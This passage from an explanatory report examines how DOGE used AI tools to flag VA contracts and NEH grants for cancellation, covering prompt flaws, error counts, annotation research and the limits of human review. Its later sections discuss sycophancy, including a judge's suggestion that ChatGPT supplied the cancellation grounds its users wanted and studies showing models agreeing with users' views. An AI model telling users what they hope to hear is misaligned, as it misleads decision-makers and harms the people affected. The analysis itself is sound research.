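Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," and compared doing so to a scene in the sitcom *The Office* in which a man follows his satnav into a lake. He blamed the flaws partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He also said that he only handed over a list, that VA employees decided what to cancel, and that no contract ended "without human review". Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* reported that he wrote on his blog that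 agency heads made the real decisions and let DOGE be the "fall guy".

Lavingia did lack the authority to cancel anything, but his warning fits less well with his ambitions for the program. He published it on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that others could use and improve it. "It would have been cool if the entire federal government used this script," he said. The two remarks are compatible if he meant the script only as a first sort. Such a sort is useful if the contracts it ranks highest are more likely to be wasteful than contracts picked at random, and criteria like these gave little reason to assume that they were.

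The VA defended the overall review more than the tool's labels. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He also promised that the VA would have a contingency plan before canceling any services to veterans or work it could not do itself. The department declined to say whether it would keep using the tool.

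Publishing the code was unusual for DOGE. According to Lavingia, Musk approved it at a staff meeting after asking how to improve the group's image. VA contractors soon wrote to ask Lavingia how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. He welcomed this as a benefit of transparency, and contractors facing cancellation have a good claim to know the criteria. The drawback is that anyone who read the code could learn to put "direct patient care" in the first 10,000 characters of their next contract.

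DOGE cut off the engineer's access on May 9, less than eight weeks after he started, according to The Public's Radio's *Former DOGE engineer on his experience working for the cost-cutting unit*. He had just told Fast Company, a business magazine, that the government was less inefficient than he had expected. He said in NPR's *Former DOGE engineer says he was 'surprised'* (2025) that nobody told him directly that the interview was the reason.

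### How many contracts the VA cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts by ProPublica's count, but Lavingia told The New York Times that he had identified more than 4,000 possible cuts. The difference may come from later runs. ProPublica's source had supplied results from "the first attempts" to run the code, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*.

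By June 2025 the VA was saying it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. It had already announced 585 cancellations in early March, before Lavingia arrived, so his tool cannot account for most of the total.

Other counts differ widely. In May the department gave Congress a list of more than 445 completed terminations. A VA official said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that winding down a contract can take months, so completed terminations lag behind decisions. Democratic staff of the Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee (2025) searched federal databases and found more than 650 contracts terminated for convenience between January 20 and May 30. Some of those may have been routine, since agencies end some contracts every year.

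The VA's own lists were unreliable. One list of 447 contracts included at least 80 that had ended under President Biden, according to the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Letter to Secretary Collins*. The total value given for the 447 contracts was $120.8 billion, far more than the $67 billion the department had given for everything it had under contract. No evidence connects the $120.8 billion figure with Lavingia's program.

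Fahrenthold and colleagues found that the VA had cancelled more than 350 of the contracts on DOGE's original list and, from March on, revived at least 35 of them. In May the VA reported 103 further cancellations, of which at least 45 looked misleading, including the contract of a hospital chaplain in Denver who had died in January. In January 2026 Angus King, a member of the Senate committee, was still asking Collins for complete information, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King Continues to Seek Answers on VA’s Canceled Contracts* (2026).

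The best later count comes from a September 2026 report by the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions and found that the VA had terminated 435 of them for convenience, worth about $1.1 billion. It had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them. This count differs from the earlier ones partly because a contract action can be a single order under a larger contract. The VA had first reported $120.9 billion rather than $1.1 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). Nothing published shows that the 2,210 actions are the same as the 2,000-odd contracts that the tool flagged.

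### Whether the tool caused any cancellation

ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the tool flagged and the VA cancelled. One maintained a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Another paid Columbia University to analyze blood samples for a research project. A third was for recruiting nurses through social media, and a fourth was for measuring and improving the care nurses gave. The true number may be considerably larger, because the reporters had to check each contract in public records and then look for people who knew what it did.

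An overlap of that size could arise largely by chance. If the VA had drawn 600 contracts at random from the 76,000 it reported that summer, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 on the tool's list. The comparison is rough, because the VA did not choose at random and two dozen is only a minimum. Even a much larger overlap would not show that the tool caused the cancellations, because officials and the model applied similar criteria. Collins had complained in February about paying consultants to make PowerPoint slides, and Lavingia's prompt listed making presentations among the tasks to bring in-house. A contract for such work could therefore be on both lists even if no official saw the model's label.

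The delay in winding down contracts also makes it hard to tell whether the tool's label led to a termination. A contract that officials had decided to cancel in early March might still have looked active when Lavingia downloaded it two weeks later. The model would then have flagged it before the termination appeared in federal records, even though the decision came first. Other contracts ended for unrelated reasons. For example, the VA reported cancelling three contracts for the maintenance of patient lifts, but the vendor had apparently gone out of business around February. Nothing shows that one of these was the ceiling-lift contract in the tool's results.

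Showing that the tool influenced a given decision would require the date of the decision, the name of the person who made it and evidence that the person had used the list. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Lavingia's account suggests that the tool had little effect. He told the New York Times reporters that DOGE had lost its credibility at the VA after the reversal in February, and that nobody seemed to listen when he brought his new list. He had some reason to play down his part by then, but the VA's retreat from its first round of cuts supports his account. GIJN credits AI with a "prominent role" in choosing which contracts to cut, but this evidence does not support so strong a claim. The tool may well have drawn officials' attention to some contracts they would otherwise have overlooked, but nobody has publicly identified one that the VA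 cancelled for that reason.

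## How was ChatGPT used to choose humanities grants to cancel?

The NEH case is better documented than the VA case. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued over the cancellations, and in March 2026 the associations published emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the lawsuit. Readers can use these records to trace a grant from its short description, through ChatGPT's answer, to DOGE's cancellation list. Fox used ChatGPT only on grants that the agency's own staff had cleared, so its answers could add grants to the list but not remove any. By the end of March 2025, a "No" from ChatGPT did little to keep a grant from being cancelled.

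### The staff's ratings

The NEH had started its own review before DOGE arrived. In February 2025 its chief information officer, Brett Bobley, told staff to check the grants awarded since 2021 against Trump's January orders. In his email *historical review of grants* (2025), Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, told DOGE that the directors of the agency's grant programs had checked their own offices' grants. They looked for DEI, "gender ideology" and "environmental justice", and rated each grant high, medium, low or not applicable. Wolfson and the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, reviewed the ratings for two days before sending them to the White House budget office. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Michael P. McDonald* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs said the two men had marked 647 grants for termination, and McDonald did not dispute the number.

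The staff had worked in the humanities for years, but they too evidently interpreted a vague order broadly. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest "high" for DEI, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). They gave the same rating to a summer institute for college teachers on the history of American environmental policy. When the lawyer asked McDonald what the institute had to do with environmental justice, he pointed to a mention of climate change in the description and said that the grant conflicted with the administration's views. The staff still marked 1,162 grants N/A, and these were the ones Fox put through ChatGPT.

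### Fox's word list

Fox began searching public grant descriptions for keywords before he and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on March 12. His keyword list, which he called "Detection Codes", included "BIPOC", "Indigenous" and "Gay", but not "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". He sorted some of the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later testified that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

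A grant for a Shaker museum's climate-controlled storage building made the "Craziest Grants" list because its description mentioned "inclusion" as part of the Shakers' social legacy. A grant for a walking tour about affordable housing in San Francisco matched the same word, apparently because the description referred to "inclusionary housing", a type of housing policy. Other search terms described work that Congress had told the NEH to support. The agency's founding statute lists the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community" among the subjects of its grants, and "Tribal" was on Fox's list of search terms. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the statute.

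It is unclear whether this list affected any cancellation. Fox testified that he discarded it. The plaintiffs replied in the American Council of Learned Societies' (ACLS) *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he emailed the spreadsheet to himself on April 3, as he finished notifying grantees. The subject line was "Crazy grants", according to ACLS's list of exhibits (2026). The email shows that he kept the spreadsheet, but not that he used it to choose grants.

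### What Fox asked ChatGPT

Wolfson sent DOGE the staff's ratings on March 13. Fox accepted the staff's DEI flags, and nobody checked whether they included grants that had nothing to do with DEI. Fox then checked the N/A grants. He testified that he wanted to find more grants to put "on the road to termination".

Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about each of the 1,162 descriptions: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving an explanation. The prompt contained no definition of DEI, no examples and no option for an unclear case.

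The words "relate at all" set an extremely low threshold. A grant with the faintest connection to DEI gets the same "Yes" as a diversity training program. Trump's order had asked agencies to list grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI, a much narrower category. A history of segregation, for example, relates to racial equality but doesn't necessarily advance a DEI program.

The low threshold mattered more at the NEH than it would have at an agency that funds bridge repairs. The humanities study people, including their languages, religions, beliefs and conflicts, so almost any project can be connected to someone's culture or identity. McMahon noted that ChatGPT frequently returned "Yes" for descriptions with general references to "history", "culture" or "identity".

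DOGE did not follow its broad first search with a more accurate review, which could have caught grants flagged by mistake. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. They did not open the applications, which explained each project's purpose and methods and had already been reviewed by outside experts.

Fox apparently tried more than one wording. In McDonald's deposition, the plaintiffs' lawyer showed him another spreadsheet of ChatGPT queries, which began "From the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants". This wording was more leading because it indicated what the user hoped to find. The other prompt told ChatGPT not to use the phrase "this initiative", which suggests that Fox had already seen answers containing it and wanted them to read better. If so, he revised the prompt to improve the style of the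 answers but still did not define DEI.

### Plastics, flap books and the writings of Moses

One of the grants that staff had marked N/A paid for a history called "How the City Became Plastic". It examined how the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American cities between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite their building codes and waste programs in its favor. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced officials to favor plastics, affecting waste management and infrastructure codes, and ended with the hashtag "#DEI". This summarized the project fairly but identified no connection to diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer also ran to almost 180 characters and began "Yes. This description", although Fox had set a limit of 120 and banned that phrase. Anyone checking the output could have seen that the model was not reliably following even simple instructions.

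Another grant went to the University of Minnesota to digitize flap books, old anatomy books with paper layers that a reader lifts to see the organs underneath. An ordinary scan flattens the layers, and the project aimed to preserve the way they work. ChatGPT labeled the project DEI because it addressed a gap in digitization practices, "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The project had nothing to do with including people, and McDonald testified that ChatGPT's reason "mischaracterizes the grant".

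ChatGPT used the same vocabulary when it connected other archival projects to DEI. One grant paid to rehouse and digitize the papers of Thomas Gage, a British general who served in North America until 1775. ChatGPT connected it to DEI because online access would promote "inclusivity and diversity in historical research". That reason would fit nearly all digitization projects, since most make something easier to access. The Roswell Museum in New Mexico sought help for objects displaced by a flood, and ChatGPT cited "the support of a collections intern" as the connection to DEI.

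A harder case is a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses outside the Hebrew Bible, such as the Book of Jubilees. The writings survive in damaged fragments, and the scholars planned to use multispectral imaging, which photographs a page under different wavelengths of light to reveal faded ink. ChatGPT labeled the project DEI, citing in one sentence its insight into ancient "Jewish thought". Whether this was an error depends on the definition of DEI, which the people involved disagreed about.

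Fox testified that any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion was DEI. By that definition, ChatGPT was arguably right about the Moses project. It was also right about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, the deadliest attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox defended labeling the film as DEI because it focused on one race. McDonald disagreed because he thought a grant involved DEI if it pushed an agenda, and a historical study of racial violence did not. The plastics and flap-book grants fit neither definition. Neither does a documentary about baseball in the United States and Japan, unless a film about two countries counts as being about a particular culture.

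McDonald's test is closer to the wording of Trump's order. Fox's test would classify most social history and much of religious studies as DEI, at least when the subject was a minority. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the spreadsheets contain no grant that ChatGPT labeled DEI because it concerned white, male or heterosexual people. ChatGPT's labels therefore matched Fox's understanding of DEI in that respect.

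These examples do not show how often ChatGPT was wrong, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to pick the most absurd answers from more than a thousand. Measuring an error rate would require a single definition of DEI and a random sample of grants. The labels were inconsistent, however, which is a fault under either definition. The NEH also pays for equipment that protects museum collections, and Fortune (2026) reported that only two of 11 grants for heating and ventilation received a DEI label. Differences in the grant descriptions might explain some of this, but how a museum describes its visitors does not determine whether a new air-conditioning system is a diversity program.

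### How many grants ChatGPT added

Some reports have overstated how many times ChatGPT answered "Yes". Fortune put the number at 1,057 of 1,163 grants, but 1,057 was the number of grants on a spreadsheet that combined ChatGPT's results with the staff's. Fox sent the spreadsheet to the NEH on March 17, five days after the first meeting. It had a "Yes" beside every grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale". The column contained ChatGPT's reason, word for word, except for grants the staff had flagged, where it contained only a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement.

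ChatGPT probably added a little over 400 active grants to the staff's list. Subtracting the staff's 647 grants from 1,057 leaves about 410, though this figure is rough because McDonald and Wolfson were still checking the ratings when Fox sent his spreadsheet. Fox later attached a list of about 440 grants to his March 19 email, *NEH Grants* (2025). These were still-active grants that staff had marked N/A but "we flagged for DEI involvement". The total number of "Yes" answers may have been higher, since Fox distinguished active grants from a longer list that included expired ones.

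For some of these grants, the stated reason did not support the label. McDonald reviewed the N/A list at the end of March. In an April 1 email exchange, Fox and McDonald's *NEH Grants Termination* (2025), he told Fox that many of the entries under "DEI Rationale" were statements such as "there is no direct connection to DEI". Either ChatGPT had answered "Yes" and then contradicted itself, or Fox had listed grants despite a "No". A careful reader could have caught either mistake from the spreadsheet alone. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's recommendation to spare these grants.

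### Nearly everything goes

McDonald testified that at a meeting on March 28, Fox and Cavanaugh widened the grounds for cancellation beyond DEI to include a poor fit with the administration's priorities and "wasteful spend", which could mean a subject that seemed too obscure. DOGE could now cancel a grant as waste even if ChatGPT's reason made no sense. On the same day, Fox asked McDonald to review about 440 N/A grants "for DEI or wasteful spend", as McDonald and Fox's *TO REVIEW* (2025) records. The plaintiffs' lawyer showed McDonald that the spreadsheet of these grants had the same number of rows and the same total, about $47 million, as the one from March 19. Fox had apparently sent the same list with an additional reason for cancelling the grants.

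Neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged the remaining 400 or so grants from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox treated these as wasteful too, unless they found them "aligned with" the Trump administration. McDonald and Wolfson could suggest exceptions only for projects about the American Revolution or projects whose cancellation would look bad. Cavanaugh added that no grant related to DEI could be an exception.

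DOGE's cancellation lists eventually included about 1,477 grants, worth more than $100 million. About 40 Biden-era grants survived, or 42 by the count in Schuessler's *DOGE’s AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* (2026). Most were editions of historical papers, including those of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. The list of grants to keep, filed in court as *NEH Grants* (2026), also includes the papers of Jane Addams, a social reformer who campaigned for women's right to vote. ChatGPT, however, had labeled a book about American women in Paris as DEI, apparently because it was about women.

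Fox sent the notices between April 1 and 3, with substantially the same explanation for every grantee. The version that McMahon reproduces mentions the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities, but not DEI. The historian of plastics could not have learned from it that ChatGPT had connected the project to DEI, and so had no chance to point out the mistake.

### What a label is worth when nearly every grant goes

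A classifier, meaning any method of sorting items into categories, helps with a decision only if people treat the categories differently. A spam filter saves time because the user reads the inbox and ignores the spam folder. Its accuracy would not matter if the user deleted everything in both folders.

Of roughly 1,517 NEH grants, DOGE cancelled about 1,477 and kept 40. If it followed Cavanaugh's rule, it cancelled all 1,057 grants on the combined DEI list, along with about 420 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label. A grant's chance of cancellation would therefore have been about 91 percent without the label and 100 percent with it. These are estimates, since DOGE compiled its lists on different dates, but even with modest errors in the counts, most grants without the label would still have been cancelled.

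Correcting all of ChatGPT's mistakes would have saved few grants under these rules. A correct "No" would have moved the flap-book grant from a group in which every grant lost its funding to one in which about nine in ten did. Officials chose most of the 40 grants that survived in the second group for famous names or a connection to the country's founding, and the library's anatomy books had neither.

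Grants labelled as DEI could not get even the narrow exceptions open to other grants. The label also gave DOGE a written reason for cancelling each grant while DEI was still the stated ground, and those reasons later became evidence against the government in court. Fox and Cavanaugh might have cancelled as many grants without ChatGPT, since they had a simpler way of choosing them from the start. On March 12, the day they first met McDonald, Cavanaugh sent him a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards that the NEH had made while Biden was president and that still had money left to take back. That list was closer in size to the final set of cancelled grants than the DEI list that Fox produced with ChatGPT five days later.

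## Why did the models err, and would newer ones do better?

The errors at the VA and the NEH had several causes, most of them in how people wrote the prompts and chose the input. Experts who reviewed the VA code for ProPublica also put some of the blame on the older OpenAI models that Lavingia used, which they considered unfit for complex tasks. In the NEH case, the government argued that any bias against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. The court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, according to the law blog SDNY Blog. The ruling deals with legal responsibility and does not establish which errors a better model would have avoided.

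### Sorting the errors by cause

Researchers who use language models to label texts face a similar problem. They write a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for each category, and compare the model's labels with those of human coders. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposes a way to find the cause when the two disagree. A reviewer reads the document alongside the written rule. If the rule clearly supports one label, the other is a mistake, whether the model or the human coder made it. If the rule is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, somebody needs to rewrite it. Sometimes rewriting isn't enough, because nobody has decided what the category should cover.

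Tai and Li tried this on two published codebooks, one for news reports of political violence in Pakistan and one for statements about European Council summits. They found underspecified or conflicting rules in both. Rewriting those rules reduced errors on documents they had set aside for testing.

DOGE's errors can be sorted in much the same way. ChatGPT's label for the history of plastics was a model error, since no plausible reading of DEI covers municipal building codes. The VA prompt contradicted itself on medical equipment, which was a defect in the written rules. Rewording the prompt could not have settled the case of the project on writings attributed to Moses, because Fox and McDonald defined DEI differently, and someone with authority had to choose between their definitions before anyone could write a clear prompt.

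Tai and Li's procedure assumes that the model has the whole document it is labeling. DOGE's tools often gave the model only part of it, which caused another group of errors.

### What the models never received

Lavingia cut the text off at 10,000 characters, and Fox left out the grant applications. Either choice would have handicapped any model. The limits of the VA's older model partly excuse Lavingia, but Fox had no comparable reason.

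Other necessary information was not in the contracts. ProPublica found that the VA prompt did not explain which contracts federal law requires, and that the model labeled a core part of the department's procurement system "munchable." The prompt also referred to whether a price was "reasonable" but gave no prices for comparison. Jaquith, the former Treasury contracting official, said this was hard even for a person to work out. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters on the story, told GIJN that the model had no information about what the people working under these contracts did.

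The coding of Tai and Li's summit statements suggests how much a written rule can leave out. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The coders who developed the summit codebook reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while other people working only from its published text reached about 0.43. Presumably the original team had settled many hard cases in discussion and never written the answers down. Experienced VA contracting staff have much unwritten knowledge of this kind, which Lavingia, on his second day, could not have put into a prompt.

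The model was only partly responsible for the wrong contract values. It erred when it picked an irrelevant number from a page, though the ambiguous request made that more likely. Even a perfect reading of an outdated contract would have produced the wrong amount. Lavingia exposed the tool to both problems by choosing not to use USAspending.

### Whether a definition would have helped

People, like models, have trouble applying vague criteria. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three authors, all doctoral students, labeled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models labeled the same texts under the same written rules.

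The models had the most trouble with texts that had also divided the students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The authors then rewrote the rules for one task, clarifying definitions, listing what to include and exclude, and explaining how to label mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The students had written the new rules and were labeling the same texts again, which probably inflated their scores but cannot explain the models' improvement. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

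A definition of DEI would probably have made ChatGPT's labels more consistent, but might not have fully controlled them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the definitions they receive or rely on what a label usually means. They shuffled the definitions among the labels. If the definition of a rally appeared under "march", for example, a model that followed the definitions would label a rally "march". On news reports of American protests, Mistral 7B followed the shuffled definitions in only 10.8 percent of cases and kept the original label in 55.8 percent. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3.2 and 30.3 percent, and most of the other answers matched neither.

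This suggests that a model with a strong prior association for "DEI" might keep applying it even if the prompt defined the term narrowly. But the test was more severe than narrowing a familiar term, because its definitions contradicted the labels outright. The models in this part of the study were also small and old. Fox could also have avoided the problem by leaving out the term and asking whether a grant paid for a specific activity, such as diversity training. Tai and Li did something similar as a check, replacing the category names with codes such as "L001" so that only the definitions carried meaning.

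Another risk is that a user can try different models or prompts until one gives the answer they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the small models' labels for about half. These are error rates for statistical conclusions, not for individual labels, and a slight bias in the labels can reverse a conclusion.

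On average, the prompt's wording had little effect on that risk. But by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrases, the researchers could get a statistically significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The risk is therefore greatest when someone tries several wordings and keeps the one whose results they like. Fox apparently used more than one wording at the NEH, and he was looking for additional grants to cancel.

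### Did the question invite a yes?

McMahon suggested a further cause in her ruling, writing that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancellation, and had supplied them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. ChatGPT could have detected a pattern in the requests only if its input still included earlier ones, for example because Fox pasted the descriptions into one long chat. If he sent each description separately, the only clue to what he wanted was the wording of the question.

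The yes-or-no format probably did not cause the problem by itself. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models do the same. He asked them questions about legal texts in two forms, as a choice between two named options and as a yes-or-no question. In English, all five models favored "no" more in the yes-or-no form. GPT-4o chose the named option equivalent to "no" 1,265 times out of 3,394, and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes-or-no form. Grant descriptions may produce a different pattern, but ChatGPT evidently did not answer "Yes" to everything Fox sent, since it did not label most of the heating and ventilation grants as DEI.

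A user's stated opinion has a clearer effect on a model's answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7 percent of the time, averaged over seven model families. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases.

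Fox's main prompt stated no opinion, although his more leading version came close to stating one. The low threshold set by the words "at all" is a simpler explanation than sycophancy for most of the doubtful labels, but it doesn't explain the plastics label, for which the model identified no connection. Sycophancy and the required format may both have contributed to that label. The format put the label before any analysis, unless the model had first worked through the question in hidden reasoning.

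### Corrections that ran in one direction

DOGE staff corrected the VA tool, but all three surviving clarifications made it flag more contracts. Such a change usually makes a tool catch some items it had missed, but also flag some it had rightly left alone. People who check only for missed items will notice the improvement but not the new errors.

Suppose that 1 percent of the VA's 76,000 contracts, or 760, are dispensable, and that a tool flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 684 contracts correctly and 3,762 wrongly. Only about 15 percent of the flagged contracts would be dispensable, even though the tool had labeled 95 percent of all the contracts correctly. A tool that flagged nothing would have labeled 99 percent correctly. The assumed rates are invented, and nobody has measured the VA tool's actual accuracy.

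Suppose someone complains that the tool flags too few contracts. A revised prompt raises the share of dispensable contracts it finds to 95 percent, but doubles the share of needed contracts it flags to 10 percent. The change adds 38 correct flags and 3,762 wrong ones, and fewer than 9 percent of all flags are now correct. The person who complained might still be pleased, because the tool now finds half of the dispensable contracts it had missed.

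The share of correct flags also depends on how common waste is. If 10 percent of the contracts were dispensable, two-thirds of the original tool's flags would be right. An official who accepted DOGE's guess that a tenth of the spending was waste would therefore have trusted the list far more than one who thought waste was rare. Reading a random sample of the flagged contracts could show which official was right. In the original example, a reviewer who read 100 would expect to find about 85 that the department needed.

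The models did not learn from corrections, so finding those 85 would not have changed how the tool labeled the next contract unless someone also rewrote the prompt. By Lavingia's account, VA staff corrected the wrong contract values, but those corrections left the tool as prone to that mistake as before. At the NEH, Fox used the same prompt for every description, according to an exhibit listed by ACLS, so the missing definition could affect all 1,162 answers.

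Uncorrected errors in one review can also affect later ones. In December 2025 the National Institutes of Health introduced a text screen that reportedly checks grant applications against at least 235 terms. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) quotes a lawsuit, filed in September 2026, that alleges the agency built the screen from words that appeared frequently in grants terminated in 2025. If that is true, every grant cancelled by mistake could have helped put its vocabulary on the list. The screen appears to be a keyword search, and no evidence connects it with the tools at the VA or the NEH.

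### What a fixed model makes possible

A model that does not learn is also easier to audit. An auditor can rerun the same document with one phrase of the prompt changed and see which labels change. A human reviewer remembers the document and may be more tired, or more careful, the second time. A consistent mistake is also easier to find and fix than a thousand unrelated ones, because a single change to the prompt can correct every instance.

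Fox could have tried several definitions of DEI and compared the results for a few dollars. Braun paid $12.38 for about 38,000 answers from GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. At that rate, running all 1,162 NEH descriptions through the model once would have cost about 40 cents.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend running several models and having people read the texts the models disagree on. In their data, the models disagreed about three times as much on texts the students had disagreed on as on other texts. This method would not reveal errors that all the models share, such as those caused by a missing page.

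An audit of this kind needs a record of the exact model version, prompt, input and settings, and it must happen before the company withdraws the model. Even then, the labels may vary slightly between runs because the software usually chooses words partly at random. Lavingia's published code and the NEH court exhibits, which include Fox's prompt and the grant descriptions, provide material for a partial test. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either prompt on newer models, so a comparison of old and new models has to rely on the causes of the original errors and on research with other texts.

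### What a current model would change

A current model would probably avoid most of the plain misreadings. Many models now work through intermediate steps before they answer, which can keep them from classifying a history of building codes as related to diversity. They are also better at keeping to a length limit and at distinguishing a contract's total value from its first-year price. However, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent medium-sized models labeled texts about as well as the largest ones. Once a model is reasonably capable, clear rules seem to matter more than additional power.

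Current models can also process much longer documents than the model Lavingia used, although details deep inside a long text can still be harder for them to find than details on the first page. The larger capacity would have removed his technical reason for truncating the contracts, but his code did the truncating, so a new model would have received the same 10,000 characters.

A newer model would still have to fill in any definition missing from the prompt, and it can fill in a different one. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. The models' behavior stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9 percent. Large drops in performance were almost twice as likely for requirements the prompt left unstated as for stated ones. An official who upgraded the model without defining DEI could therefore get a different list of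 grants and have no written standard for deciding which list was right.

Models also met each requirement less reliably when the prompt contained more requirements, and the effect was larger in smaller models. An older model would have had more trouble than a current one with the VA prompt, which had dozens of categories and exceptions. But a model that follows instructions more closely will also apply a bad rule more closely, including the one that made internet connections "munchable". A current model might add that a hospital cannot work without an internet connection, but only if the prompt leaves room for comments, and Fox's prompt left very little.

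Newer models could find some of the necessary information about the agency themselves. A model working as an agent, which can search databases and carry out a series of steps, could look up a contract on USAspending, read the law behind it and check the department's staffing figures, if its user gave it access and asked it to. Some necessary information would still be missing, such as whether a particular hospital could spare a nurse to run the training that a contractor now provides.

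Sycophancy persists in the newest models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, advised people who already leaned toward one choice. Every model gave more considerations for that choice than against it, and newer models showed no significant improvement. The study tested advice, which is different from labeling documents, but the result is a reason to keep the answer the user hopes for out of the prompt.

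A better model would not have fixed the one-sided corrections, which depended on the complaints that DOGE staff chose to act on. It would probably have followed the same three clarifications more reliably than the old model did and flagged more contracts.

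## What did human review of the AI output amount to?

In both cases the government said that people, not AI, had made the decisions. This is true in the narrow sense that neither model could cancel anything. But a reviewer can reliably catch a model's mistakes only if they know that a model produced the label, have the underlying documents and time to read them, and can reject the label. VA staff had the documents, but the deadlines on record left little time to read them, and nobody has published how they handled Lavingia's list. At the NEH, the man who objected to the labels could not overrule them, and the two men who could had read only short descriptions of the grants.

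### The Veterans Affairs review before the tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs gave its fullest account of its review in early March 2025, when it announced 585 contract cancellations. It called the review "deliberative" and "multi-level", and said it had involved the career employees responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. The career employees could reportedly stop a cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans' care or services.

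Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Military Times (2025) reported a claim that officials had ended contracts with "little to no consultation with key staffers". VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to argue for keeping a service, and one recalled having just a few hours.

According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary of a report by the VA's inspector general, VA contracting officials received a list of 1,049 contract actions on February 21. They had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval from deputy under secretaries and report back, which works out to about 95 an hour across the department. Some offices did not finish, and the director of one contracting office told the inspector general that VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. Contracts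 could therefore be terminated even if nobody had read them.

An internal email obtained by ProPublica warned that a contract was on a list of possible terminations and told anyone who found this unacceptable to send a justification up the chain of command. The sender wrote that earlier requests had limited the justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or about 40 words.

In forty words, an employee could explain that ceiling lifts move patients who cannot stand, and that patients and nurses will be injured if the lifts break. But forty words are too few to explain what a cancer registry does, which laws require it and which studies would stop without it. Staff also had to show that a contract was essential, while the email gave no reason for ending it.

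The February deadline and the 255-character limit came before Lavingia's tool. They show how DOGE and the department's leaders treated expert review in general, but not how anyone checked the tool's output.

The VA also had a more careful method, a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care, required skills the department could not hire, or covered administrative work such as scheduling. Bureaucracy Times reports that the deadlines left no time to use it properly. Even with more time, the questionnaire would have missed some errors, because its questions were close to the criteria in Lavingia's prompt. An employee answering honestly about an office's internet connection, for example, would have had to say that it provided no direct care. Reviewers who apply the same rule as the model can catch its misreadings, but they will tend to repeat any mistake in the rule.

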